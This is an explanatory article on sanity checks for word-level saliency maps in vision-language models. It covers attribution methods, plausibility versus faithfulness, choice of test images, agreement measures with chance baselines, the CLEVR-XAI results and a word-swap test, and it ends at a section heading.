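# Sanity checks for saliency maps in vision-language models: does the highlighted region match the word being explained?

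## What a word-level saliency map shows, and why it needs a check

A saliency map is a grid of scores over an image, usually drawn as a heat map, and is meant to show how much each region contributed to one chosen output of a model. Vision-language models take images and text together, so a map can concern a single word. Suppose a photograph shows a dog on the left and a cat on the right, and the map for the word "cat" highlights the cat. This map alone can't establish that the model associates the word with the animal, although most viewers would draw that conclusion. The same procedure might also highlight the cat for the word "dog", perhaps because the cat is better lit.

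In this example, "cat" is the target word, the cat in the image is the referent, and the dog, which the word does not name, is a distractor. An attribution method takes a model, an image and a target word and produces a map. There are many such methods, and researchers have tested them unevenly. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) reviewed studies from January 2020 to early 2024 on explaining models that take several kinds of input. It found that attention-based explanations were the most common and that the evaluation of explanations was largely unsystematic.

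### How an image reaches a word

A vision-language model cuts the image into small squares, called patches, and turns each patch into a vector, which is a list of numbers. It also turns text into vectors. Each unit of input is called a token. A text token is a word or a piece of a word, and a visual token is one patch or, in some models, several neighbouring patches merged together. In each layer, the model uses attention to pass information between tokens. It compares each token with every token available to it, converts the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and mixes in the other tokens' information in those proportions. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads.

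Three types of model matter here, and they differ in where the word meets the image.

A dual encoder scores how well a text fits an image. The best-known one is CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). One network encodes the image as a vector, another encodes the text, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. *The CLIP Model is Secretly an Image-to-Prompt Converter* (2023) explains that the image vector comes from a special class token and the text vector from the token that marks the end of the sentence. The two networks don't interact before the score is computed, so the attention weights inside the image encoder are identical for "cat", "dog" and "parliament", and the word can influence a map only through the score. Because the text encoder reduces the whole text to one vector, people who want a map for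 "cat" normally supply just "cat" or "a photo of a cat". When CLIP classifies images, it converts its similarities with many class names into probabilities. A map can therefore explain either the raw similarity with "cat" or the probability of "cat" against "dog", and the two maps can differ.

Late-interaction models keep the patches apart for longer. ColPali, which finds document pages for a text query, stores one vector for each of 1,024 patches, a grid of 32 by 32. At its input size of 448 by 448 pixels, each patch is 14 pixels wide, and no map of patch scores can be finer than that. *ColPali* (2024) defines the match between a query q and a page d as

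S(q, d) = Σᵢ maxⱼ ⟨qᵢ, dⱼ⟩

where qᵢ is the vector of the i-th query token, dⱼ the vector of the j-th patch, and the angle brackets stand for the dot product. Each query token contributes through its single best patch. Newer retrieval models such as ColQwen3-4B keep this patch-level design on a different language model, according to *Spatially-Grounded Document Retrieval via Patch-to-Region Relevance Propagation* (2025).

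The remaining type writes text. In LLaVA 1.5, an open 2023 model used in much interpretability work, an image encoder processes 576 patches and a small adapter network converts the results into visual tokens. These go before the prompt, and a language model then repeatedly predicts the next token and appends it. A causal mask lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. Because the image comes before the question, the question cannot alter the visual tokens.

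Any saliency map of a vision-language model assumes that the visual token at a given position still carries information about that part of the picture. Attention inside the image encoder runs in all directions, so it could scatter this information. Neo, Ong and colleagues tested the assumption in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) by replacing selected visual tokens in LLaVA 1.5 with an average token. When they replaced the tokens over an object (12.6 on average), 33% of the objects the model had mentioned disappeared from its descriptions. Also replacing the directly adjacent tokens, for 33.4 in all, raised this to 72%. Replacing similar numbers of random tokens, or of tokens picked by a gradient method, removed fewer objects. The information therefore stays near the object, though it extends about a patch beyond it. However, the researchers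 used only small objects, and only images in which the model stopped identifying the object once noise covered it, which excluded cases where the model guesses from context.

### Five families of attribution method

The simplest map takes the attention weights from a word's token to the visual tokens, averages them over heads and arranges them on the image grid. *Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently* (2026) treats a higher weight on the image tokens as a greater contribution to the generated word. This interpretation is contested. A weight measures how strongly two tokens match but leaves out what information passes between them, and some tokens, called attention sinks, draw a large share of attention regardless of the text. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, recounts the dispute over text models. Jain and Wallace found in 2019 that very different attention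 weights often left the output nearly unchanged, Wiegreffe and Pinter objected to how they had constructed those alternatives, and the question remains unsettled. To account for the information passed between tokens, *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each attention weight by what the visual token directly adds to the generated word's score, and drops the negative values.

A gradient measures how much an output would change if some internal value changed slightly. Grad-CAM, built for image classifiers, takes the feature maps of a late layer, weights each by the average gradient of the class score, and adds them up. *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) introduces a method that carries relevance through all the attention layers. For a model in which image and text tokens share one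 sequence, the method starts from an identity matrix R, in which each token is relevant only to itself. At each layer, it multiplies the attention weights by the gradient of the chosen output, discards negative products and averages over heads to get a matrix Ā. It then updates R to R + Ā·R. After the last layer, the row of R for the token used for the prediction holds one score per patch. The target word affects every layer's update through the gradient, which plain attention maps don't use. On CLIP-type models, *Disentangling Hallucinations* (Bilgiç et al., 2026) describes gradient-map scores spreading to regions close in meaning to the target word. For example, a map for "cat" might also highlight a nearby dog.

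One kind of saliency map scores each patch by the dot product or cosine between its vector and the word's vector. Late-interaction models already compute these similarities when they score a match. For a query about the hour with the highest electricity generation, the map for "hour" on a chart page highlights the printed words "hourly" and "hours" and the axis that shows the hours. But the map displays all the similarities, while the match score uses only the largest one for each word, so much of what a viewer sees is not part of the score. Dual encoders have a more basic problem, because their training compares whole images with whole texts and does not directly align single patches with words. The ColPali team tried to build a late-interaction retriever directly on such an encoder and reported "abysmal" performance, which they attributed to this lack of alignment.

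The logit lens decodes visual tokens into words. It takes a visual token's vector at a middle layer and passes it through the output step that normally produces the next word, which gives a probability for every vocabulary word at every patch. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses these probabilities to see which words, such as "cat" or "bottle", the model associates with each patch. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) gives the example of a plate whose tokens decode to "plate", "white" and "round" only from the middle layers onward. It also points out that, under causal masking, these readings depend on the image alone. The map for "cat" differs from the map for "dog" because each uses a different vocabulary entry, but neither changes with the question. The map shows what a patch encodes, which the model may ignore when it answers. Even what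 the patch encodes is uncertain, since *LatentLens* (2026) argues that the logit lens tends to return a plausible next token, which may not be what the patch encodes. On one patch where LatentLens finds "couch", the logit lens gives "so potato".

*Perturbation.* Occlusion covers part of the image, runs the model again and records how far the output falls. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, do this with many random masks at once. The score of a pixel is the average output over all the masked images in which that pixel stayed visible:

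S(λ) = E[ f(I ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1 ]

Here I is the image, M a random mask, λ a pixel and f the output, which can be a class probability or the probability of the next word in a caption. The method needs no access to the inside of the model, but it requires many runs, and the masked images look unlike anything in the training data. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that an oval region on a blank canvas may lead a classifier to output "balloon".

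### A word in the prompt and a word in the answer

A map for the word "cat" can concern a word the model produced or one the user supplied. In the question "What is the cat lying on?", the user supplied the word, so the model never had to produce it and there is no probability of "cat" to explain. Researchers can still read the attention weights or similarities of its token, but gradient and perturbation methods need a number to explain, which the researcher has to choose. In a dual encoder, that number is the match score. For a model that writes text, a common substitute is to ask "Is there a cat in this image?" and explain the score of the answer "Yes", as Neo and colleagues did for their gradient baseline. This explains a yes-or-no decision, which is close to explaining the word but not the same.

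If the model itself writes "a dog and a cat", the natural target for the map is the probability of "cat" at that point in the sentence. This probability depends on the image, the prompt and every earlier word. After "a dog and a", "cat" is likely even without an image, so a correct map might be almost empty. The model predicts each word at the position just before it, so attention weights from the position of "cat" belong to the prediction of the next word. Some papers also offer maps for a whole sentence, as *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (2025) does alongside its word-level maps, but a sentence-level map cannot show whether "cat" and "dog" depend on different parts of the image.

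### Looking right and being right

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, which people often conflate. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to humans, so a plausible map highlights what a person would highlight. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the process that produced the model's output, so a faithful map highlights what the model actually used. Their example of the danger is a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and believes it. They conclude that human judgement and human-made labels should not be used to test faithfulness, because both bring in assumptions about what the model should have done.

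On this view, comparing a map with a box around the cat tests plausibility. Petsiuk and colleagues make the same point with a photograph of a car on a road. If the classifier relied on the road, a map that correctly highlights the road scores poorly.

In recent work, Gong and colleagues still treat high overlap between a model's saliency map and human-drawn boxes as a sign of faithful reasoning. They trained a model with a reward for this overlap, and the share of the map inside the boxes rose from 19% in the original model to 30%. Because the training rewarded this overlap, the rise alone cannot show that the model now relies more on those regions. The paper also reports deletion tests of its mapping method, which are relevant to faithfulness because they remove the highlighted pixels and measure the effect on the output.

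Deletion tests are also limited because they work best when the parts of an image contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg list this assumption without endorsing it. If a cat's head and body are each enough to produce the word "cat", removing either one changes little, so both look unimportant. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes every current measure of faithfulness as a proxy with its own assumptions, so conclusions can vary between tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful and call for measuring degrees of faithfulness instead.

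Plausibility is still useful, but a map can look plausible even if it doesn't depend on the word being explained. Photographers usually make their subject large and central, and captions name that subject. If a dog fills 60% of the frame, a random point lands on it 60% of the time, and a map that always highlights the centre of the image probably does better. A map that highlights whatever is bright and sharp-edged will also find the dog. Neo and colleagues selected small objects that cover 2 to 4% of the image. A random point would hit one of these at most one time in 25, so a hit is much stronger evidence that the map depends on the word.

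In the photograph with both animals, a map that always highlights the cat gets full marks for "cat" and none for "dog", so a researcher who tested only "cat" would report a perfect score. A viewer also cannot detect a broken map by looking at it. Chaszczewicz describes 2018 experiments by Adebayo and colleagues in which several methods produced much the same map for a trained network and for one with random weights.

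### When the map misses the object

The map for "cat" can highlight the dog for three reasons, and it looks the same in each case.

The attribution method may have failed. In that case, the model used the patches over the cat, but the map highlights others because an attention sink drew the weights or the scores leaked to a related animal.

A map that misses the named object may still be right, because the model may have used something else. Petsiuk and colleagues show a photograph of sheep in which a classifier also reports a cow. Their map for "cow" highlights a black sheep, which the network had apparently mistaken for one. The map fails when scored against the true position of a cow, since the picture contains no cow, but it explains the error well. Models can also rely on surroundings, such as grass when identifying a cow, or on the text alone. If a model used only the text, no region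 of the image is the correct one to highlight.

The last possibility is that the reference region is wrong. An annotator may have missed a second cat, or drawn a loose box that includes half the dog. Some words also have no single correct region. In ColPali's chart, "hour" matches both the printed word "hourly" and the axis that shows the hours, so a sensible map that highlights both would be scored as a partial miss if the reference box covered only one.

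## Choosing test words and images and scoring the maps

To test a map for the word "cat", a researcher needs images in which someone has already recorded where the cat is. Agreement with that record measures plausibility, unless there is separate evidence that the model used the cat. A good test set therefore does two jobs. It makes it likely that the model relied on the named object, and it contains images on which a map unrelated to the word would score badly. A workable procedure is:

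1. Take images with a box or outline around each object, and list the objects that a single word identifies.
2. Keep images with two such objects that don't overlap, are similar in size and lie away from the centre.
3. Ask the model about both objects and keep the images on which it is right about both.
4. Produce one map per word, with the same settings for each.
5. Put the map and the recorded region on the same grid and compute the scores.
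6. Score a random map, a centre-fixed map and a whole-image box on the same images, and report these chance levels next to the results.

The researcher should fix the measure and any threshold before looking at the scores, because both can change which method comes out ahead.

### Where known regions come from

COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, has outlines of individual objects in 80 categories. It suits single target words such as "dog", and many of its photographs show several categories at once. Three other datasets attach descriptive phrases to COCO objects. The phrases in RefCOCO come from a two-player game in which one player described an object and the other had to find it, so they are short and often give a position, such as "man on left". RefCOCO+ used the same game but banned position words. RefCOCOg has longer phrases that people wrote outside the game. In all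 three, the image often contains other objects of the same category, which serve as difficult distractors. The word "man" alone may therefore fit several people in the image, so the map has to be made for the whole phrase. A poor score could then result from the model processing "left" incorrectly rather than from a fault in the map.

Flickr30k Entities links noun phrases in photo captions to bounding boxes. It is useful for models that write captions because the target word appears in a natural sentence. But many of its phrases name large things or groups of people, so their boxes are large too. Boxes also include background around any object that isn't rectangular, so outlines are better where they exist.

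Composite grids need no object annotation. In the grid pointing game, a researcher joins several single-subject photographs into one image and requests a map for one subject. The score is the share of the map's positive values inside the correct cell. In a 2 by 2 grid, chance is exactly one in four, all regions have the same size, and the researcher can move the referent to any cell. But a map for "dog" that highlights only the grass around the dog still gets a full score, since the grass lies in the same cell. The test measures whether the map highlights the right photograph, which is easier than highlighting the right object. The seams between photographs can also cut through patches. A 2 by 2 composite fits the 24 by 24 patches of LLaVA 1.5 exactly, but in a version of CLIP that divides the image into 7 by 7 patches, the seams run through the middle row and column, whose patches then mix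 photographs.

Rendered scenes provide exact object outlines because a program places the objects. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, built an early benchmark of this kind for questions about images, using simple solids on a plain grey surface. The background carries no information about the answer, whereas the background of a photograph might. However, rendered scenes cover a small vocabulary and look different from the photographs on which most vision-language models were trained.

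### Rules for selecting images and words

Each image needs two nameable objects, so that a map that always highlights the more striking one fails for the other word. The two should be similar in size, because an average over both words would hide how much easier the larger one is to hit. The minimum object size should depend on the patch size. Zeng, Huang and colleagues excluded objects below 0.05% of the image area in *Investigating Compositional Challenges in Vision-Language Models for Visual Grounding* (2024). On a grid of 576 patches, that limit is less than a third of one patch, so it would admit objects that no patch-level map could outline. Several patches would be a safer minimum, especially as Neo and colleagues found that information about an object extends about a patch beyond it.

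Neither object should cover the centre of the image, where photographers tend to place their subject. Varying which side the referent is on also helps. Adding a mirrored copy of each image is an easy way to do this if the image contains no writing and the prompt doesn't mention left or right.

Each word should have one referent in the image. Two cats make "cat" ambiguous, and "wheel" and "car" make a poor test pair because one region contains the other. Incomplete labels can hide ambiguity. Zeng and colleagues built their benchmark, ARPGrounding, from Visual Genome, a set of over 100,000 photographs with labelled objects, attributes and relations. The benchmark includes pairs of objects of the same class, such as a brown dog and a black dog. The researchers warn that two dogs might both be white and fluffy even though the labels mention only one dog's colour and the other's coat. They therefore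 required the two attributes to be different values of the same kind, such as two colours, and checked this with WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. They filtered the relation pairs by hand because different labels can mean the same thing ("above table" and "on top of table"). They also removed pairs with overlapping boxes.

The last rule is that the model must be right about both objects. In one CLEVR-XAI scene, the model was asked the colour of a yellow rubber ball and answered "brown". The maps highlighted a small brown cylinder, and all eleven methods scored zero. Arras and colleagues conclude that the model had based its answer on the wrong object. Including such cases in the average would lower the score of maps that explained the error correctly. For a model that writes text, a question such as "Is there a cat in this image?" can serve as the check, and a second question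 about an absent object can catch models that answer "yes" to everything.

A correct answer still does not prove that the model used the referent. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, tested eleven image classifiers and found some that predicted well even though their maps had almost no localisation precision. Neo and colleagues used a stricter filter, covering the object and keeping the image only if the model then stopped identifying it. Every filter limits the findings to the images it keeps, so researchers should report how many images each one removed.

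### Measures of agreement

There is no standard score for an explanation. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications on the automatic evaluation of explanations and sorted their measures into 41 groups. Only a few of these measures compare a map with a known region.

In the formulas below, sᵢ is the map's score in cell i of a grid with N cells, and R is the set of cells that the referent covers. The simplest measure is the pointing game, which looks only at the highest score:

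hit = 1 if the cell with the largest sᵢ lies in R, otherwise 0

The hit rate is the average over all cases. It depends only on where each map peaks, so a map with one bright cell on the cat and heavy noise elsewhere still counts as a hit, while an otherwise good map counts as a miss if its peak is an attention sink in a corner. Some implementations also accept a peak within 15 pixels of the region, which roughly triples the target area and the chance level for an object of 40 by 40 pixels.

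The share of map mass inside the region uses every cell:

share = Σ sᵢ over i in R / Σ sᵢ over all i

This measure has several names, including "relevance mass accuracy" in CLEVR-XAI and "energy pointing" in *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026), which tests maps for video classifiers. It favours maps that leave the background empty. A map confined to the cat's head gets the maximum score, which is reasonable if the head was enough for the model to recognise the cat. The formula requires non-negative scores, so researchers must first discard negative values or make them positive.

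Intersection over union (IoU) first turns the map into a yes-or-no region B, for instance all cells above a threshold t:

IoU = |B ∩ R| / |B ∪ R|

It favours maps that fill the outline of the object. Arras and colleagues object that a model may recognise an object by part of its surface, and a map that accurately highlights that part would then score lower.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on the order of the scores. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen cell inside the region outscores a randomly chosen cell outside it, with ties counting half:

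AUROC = P(sᵢ > sⱼ) + ½ P(sᵢ = sⱼ), with i in R and j outside R

AUROC weights all background cells equally, so a large, easy background can produce a high score even if the brightest spot is in the wrong place.

Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) comes from research on eye movements, where it measures how high a map is at the points people looked at. With the referent's cells in place of those points, it is

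NSS = (1/|R|) Σ (sᵢ − μ)/σ over i in R

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the whole map. NSS gives the height of the map on the referent in standard deviations above average. Its maximum depends on the size of the region: for a map that is constant on R and zero elsewhere, it is √((1 − a)/a), where a is the fraction of the image that R covers. A given NSS is therefore more impressive for a large object than for a small one.

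### A map of 16 cells

Suppose a map on a 4 by 4 grid has the following scores, given as percentages of its total mass. The referent covers the two bold cells at the left edge.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Row 2 | **18** | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Row 3 | **12** | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Row 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 22 |

The referent holds 18 + 12 = 30 hundredths, so the share is 0.30. It covers 2 of 16 cells, so a map unrelated to the word would put 2/16 = 0.125 there on average. The map concentrates 2.4 times as much mass on the referent as chance would. The other measures give a mixed verdict:

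| Measure | This map | Random map, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | 0 | 0.125 |
| Share of mass | 0.30 | 0.125 |
| IoU, four highest cells | 0.50 | 0.105 |
| AUROC | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| NSS | 1.53 | 0 |

The map fails the pointing game because its highest score (22) is in the bottom right corner, outside the referent. Its AUROC is high, at 26/28 or about 0.93, because each referent cell outscores 13 of the 14 other cells. The referent's average score is 15, compared with a mean of 6.25 and a standard deviation of 5.73 for the whole map, so NSS is about 1.53. A researcher could call this map excellent or a failure depending on whether they reported only AUROC or only the pointing game. Reporting the share of mass together with the hit rate would show that the map finds the referent but has a competing peak.

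### Thresholds, resizing and split words

If the threshold is half the maximum score, a single high-scoring cell can change the IoU sharply. In the example, three cells pass (22, 18 and 12) and the IoU is 2/3. If the corner scored 40 instead of 22, the threshold would rise to 20, only the corner would pass, and the IoU would drop to zero. Selecting a fixed number of cells avoids this problem, and Trędowicz and colleagues use the top 25%. But that rule limits the IoU for small objects. When four cells are selected and the referent covers two, the IoU can be at most 0.50, which is the example's score. For an object that covers 2.5% of the image, the maximum is 0.10.

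Plotting code often rescales a map by subtracting the lowest score so that the map starts at zero. In the example, this raises the share of mass from 0.30 to 0.38. Squaring the scores raises it to 0.41. Neither step changes the order of the cells, so the pointing game and AUROC results stay the same. The share of mass is therefore comparable between two methods only if their maps are processed the same way.

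A map has one score per patch, while an outline follows pixels, so one must be resized to match the other. Cedro and Chlebus enlarge their Grad-CAM maps by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring scores. This spreads some of the score across the object's edge and lowers the share inside small objects. Researchers can instead shrink the outline to the patch grid, but they must then decide when a patch belongs to the object. If any overlap counts, an object of 20 by 20 pixels can touch nine patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which together have more than four times its area. Counting each patch in proportion to how much of it the object covers avoids most of this distortion. The chance level must be calculated from the region after resizing.

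A tokenizer may split "skateboard" into "skate" and "board", which gives two maps for one word. Suppose the first map has 0.40 of its mass on the referent, and the second has 0.10 but three times the total mass. Scaling each map to sum to one and then averaging them puts 0.25 of the mass on the referent, while adding the raw maps puts 0.175 there. Taking the higher score in each cell produces a wider map, which tends to raise IoU when the referent is large but lower the share of mass on the referent.

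The better choice depends on whether the model generated the word or the word was in the prompt. If the model generated it, its log-probability is the sum of its pieces' log-probabilities, so adding the pieces' raw gradient maps explains the whole word. The first piece usually depends most on the image, since "board" is likely after "skate" whatever the image shows. If the word was in the prompt of a model with a causal mask, the last piece is more informative, because the computation at "skate" has no access to "board". Using single-token test words avoids the problem but excludes many rarer words.

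### Chance levels

For the pointing game and the share of mass, the average score of a random map equals the fraction of the image that the referent covers. In the three datasets that Cedro and Chlebus used, the recorded region covers on average 1.4% of the image (collapsed lungs on chest X-rays), 18.1% (lung infections) and 29.7% (pets). A share of 0.30 would therefore be far above chance for collapsed lungs but no better than chance for pets.

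Zeng and colleagues report random baselines next to their pointing-game results, so readers can correct for this. With Grad-CAM-style maps, CLIP reached 57.5% on Visual Genome and 56.8% on ReferIt, a set of photographs with descriptive phrases. Random pointing scored 11.2% and 24.3%, respectively. As a fraction of the possible improvement over chance, (score − chance)/(1 − chance), CLIP therefore did better on Visual Genome (0.52) than on ReferIt (0.43). On Flickr30k Entities, CLIP scored 75.3% and random pointing scored 27.2%, which gives a fraction of 0.66.

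A random map is the easiest baseline to beat. A centre-fixed map, such as a smooth bump in the middle of the image, is harder to beat, and Arras and colleagues note that pointing at the centre already does well in the pointing game. In the 4 by 4 example, a map spread evenly over the four middle cells scores zero because the referent is at the edge. If the referent covered two of the middle cells, the same map would score 0.50, and the map under test, with 0.30, would be worse than one that does not depend on the image.

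The whole-image box is mainly a check on IoU. Because it covers every referent completely, its IoU equals the referent's share of the image, which is 0.125 in the example. This score can look good on a dataset with large objects. For a completely flat map, the share of mass also equals the referent's share of the image. Its NSS is undefined because its standard deviation is zero, and code that breaks ties by taking the first cell will always point to the top left corner. If the recorded box covers nearly the whole image, every map's share of mass is close to one, so the image should be removed from the test set.

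Scoring two words together changes the chance level again. In ARPGrounding, each case has two objects and two texts, and the map for each text must have a higher average score inside the correct box than inside the other. Averaging over the box corrects for differences in size. A random map gets each text right half the time and both right 25% of the time. A map that stays the same for both texts gets exactly one right, so it scores zero. CLIP scored 9.2% on pairs that differ only in a relation, which is below the 25% expected from random maps and suggests that its maps hardly changed with the text.

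### How many cases a test needs

A hit rate from a limited number of images is an estimate. For a hit rate p on n independent cases, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

With a hit rate of 50% on 200 cases, the standard error is 0.035 and the 95% interval runs from about 43% to 57%. That many cases is enough to show that a method beats a chance level of 12.5%, but not that it is worse than a method with a hit rate of 55%. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many cases.

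Random controls show how large this noise is in practice. Trędowicz and colleagues measured how often a map's peak fell inside the correct step of an instructional video, using 300 clips for each of three model sizes. Their random maps scored 50%, 44% and 52%. These maps do not depend on the model, so the differences are due to chance. READ, the paper's proposed method, scored 59%, 53% and 58%. With 300 clips, the interval is nearly 6 points either way, so 53% alone is compatible with a chance level of about 50%. In ARPGrounding, only 370 of the 11,425 cases concern relations. On these cases, ALBEF, an image-text model from 2021, scored 29.2%, with an interval from about 25% to 34%, which just includes the chance level of 25%.

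Two words on the same image are not fully independent, because a confusing image can spoil both maps. It is safer to treat the image as the unit, for instance by repeatedly drawing images at random with replacement and recomputing the score each time. Comparing two methods on the same cases makes the comparison more precise. For example, two methods might hit 50% and 56% of the same 200 cases and disagree on only 20, with the 56% method correct on 16 of those and the other on 4. The interval for the difference is then 6 points plus or minus about 4, so the difference is probably real even though the separate intervals overlap.

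### CLEVR-XAI

CLEVR-XAI combines most of these choices and is still instructive, although the model it tested is a small network that predates current vision-language models. It extends CLEVR, a set of rendered scenes with automatically generated questions. Each of the 10,000 images in CLEVR-XAI shows 3 to 10 solids at random positions, often partly hiding one another. The solids come in eight colours, three shapes, two materials and two sizes.

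Each of the 39,761 simple questions is about one property of one object, for example "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The known region is that object. A second region contains all objects in the scene and is a weaker check that the map stays off the background. The other 100,000 questions involve comparison, counting and spatial relations, which makes it less clear which objects matter. If the question is how many objects are to the left of a grey cube, the relevant region could be the cube alone or the cube and the objects to count. Arras and colleagues derived three regions of increasing size from the program behind each question. The smallest contains only objects that the program has to single out, and the largest contains every object it selects at any step.

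The model was a Relation Network, in which a small convolutional network processes the image and further layers compare pairs of image positions together with the encoded question. The model answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly, and the researchers scored maps only for correct answers. They used the share of mass and rank accuracy. For a referent of K pixels, rank accuracy is the fraction of the map's K highest-scoring pixels that lie on the referent. It needs no threshold and is less sensitive to a few extreme values than the share of mass.

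The table gives the average scores on simple questions. A random map would score about 0.03 on the target object, which covers 428 of 16,384 pixels on average, and about 0.16 on all objects.

| Method | How it computes the map | Share of mass, target | Rank accuracy, target | Share of mass, all objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) | Passes the output score backwards, dividing it by each unit's contribution to the next layer | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
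| Excitation Backprop | LRP with a single rule in every layer | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Integrated Gradients | Adds up gradients between a baseline image and the real one | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | Averages gradients over noisy copies of the image | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Guided Backprop | Gradient that drops negative signals on the way back | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Guided Backprop multiplied by Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
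| VarGrad | Variance of gradients over noisy copies | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | Gradient at each pixel | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Gradient × Input | Gradient times pixel value | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Deconvnet | Like Guided Backprop, but ignores which units were active | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Grad-CAM | Weighted sum of late feature maps, enlarged to image size | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

Dividing the target's share by the share on all objects shows roughly how well a method selects the right object, leaving aside what it highlights in the background. A map that highlighted all objects equally would put 16% of its object mass on the target. LRP put almost 90% there and Grad-CAM 28%. The methods ranked in largely the same order on the complex questions, where LRP's share rose from 82% for the smallest region to 91% for the largest one that still depended on the question.

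These scores are based on the assumption that the model used the target object to answer. Questions about colour test this assumption, because an object's colour is visible only on the object itself. Restricting the test to these questions changed the scores of the best three methods by at most 0.02, which supports the assumption for the other simple questions too. The scores also depended on the model's certainty. LRP's share rose to 0.90 on answers with a probability above 0.99999, so some of the apparent error in a map may come from the model's uncertainty.

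The ranking depends heavily on settings. The researchers tried several variants of each method and ten ways of merging the three colour channels into one score, then kept the combination that scored best for each method on the benchmark itself. They did this openly, to give every method its best chance, but someone who doesn't already know the correct regions cannot choose settings this way. Integrated Gradients scored 0.71 with an average colour as its baseline and 0.27 with the black image that its inventors used. SmoothGrad scored at least 0.10 lower with its recommended settings.

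Arras and colleagues attribute Grad-CAM's low score to the way it averages gradients over the image, but low resolution may also contribute. The network's last convolutional layer has only 7 by 7 positions for a 128 by 128 pixel image, so each position covers about 330 pixels, while the average small target has 189. On targets above 1,000 pixels, Grad-CAM's rank accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.55. Its poor result here is therefore weak evidence that it would do badly on larger objects or with a model that has a finer grid.

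The results conflict with those of the random-weights test by Adebayo and colleagues, which Guided Backprop failed and Grad-CAM passed. CLEVR-XAI ranks Guided Backprop far above Grad-CAM. Arras and colleagues suspect that a test on a randomised network is too far removed from the prediction that the map should explain. Their data partly support this defence of Guided Backprop. The Relation Network receives the question only after its convolutional layers, so a map that did not depend on the later layers could not pick out the object in the question. Guided Backprop put about 80% of its object mass on that object. However, the network had only 12 layers, and the researchers acknowledge that such maps may depend less on the later layers in much deeper networks.

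## Changing the word and seeing whether the map moves

A map that highlights the dog for the word "dog" might do so for any word, so the word-swap test explains two words on the same image. Only the word changes between the two runs, so a map that depends on the image alone cannot be right both times. The test has five steps:

1. Choose an image with two objects that meets the selection rules above, including correct answers from the model about both objects.
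2. Produce a map for the word that names one object.
3. Produce a map for the word that names the other object, with the same method, layer, sentence and post-processing.
4. Compare the two maps with each other to see how much has changed.
5. Compare both maps with both regions to see whether the highlight has moved from one object to the other.

A difference between two words' maps doesn't show that either map is right, because the highlight can move from one patch of background to another. The difference may also be noise, since methods that use random masks, such as RISE, give a somewhat different map on every run. A researcher can measure this noise by explaining the same word twice, or by explaining "a photo of a cat" and "a picture of a cat", and then check that two different words produce a larger change. *COSE* (2023), a score for maps of image classifiers, measures both whether maps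 stay similar when the classification stays the same and whether they differ when it differs.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Two methods, A and B, produce maps for "dog" and "cat" on a photograph in which each animal covers 15% of the image.

| Method | Word | Share of mass on the dog | Share on the cat | Share on the background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "dog" | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
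| A | "cat" | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B | "dog" | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| B | "cat" | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

Method A looks good for the word "dog" because it puts more mass on the dog than on the cat, and three times as much on the dog as a random map would. It fails for "cat" because it still puts more mass on the dog. Comparing the map only with chance would not reveal this failure, since the mass on the cat is 0.30, twice the chance level of 0.15.

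One number can summarise the change:

movement = ½ [(D_dog − D_cat) + (C_cat − C_dog)]

Here D is the share of mass on the dog, C is the share on the cat, and the subscript is the word being explained. Movement is ½ (0.05 + 0.05) = 0.05 for method A and 0.40 for method B. Movement also equals the average share on the named object minus the average share on the other object, which for method A is 0.375 − 0.325 = 0.05.

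A map that stays the same when the word changes gets exactly zero, even if it sharply outlines one of the animals. A map that moves the wrong way gets a negative value. The table also separates the effect of the word from a constant bias towards one animal. Method A highlights the dog more than the cat by 0.20 for "dog" and by 0.10 for "cat", so its average bias towards the dog is 0.15, and the word shifts this by only 0.05 in either direction.

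Movement cannot exceed the total mass on the two objects, which is 0.70 here, so a diffuse map gets a low value even if it always shifts in the right direction. Reporting the share of images on which the map is correct for both words also helps. As in ARPGrounding, random maps are correct for both on 25% of images, and a map that never changes is correct for both on none.

### Keeping everything else the same

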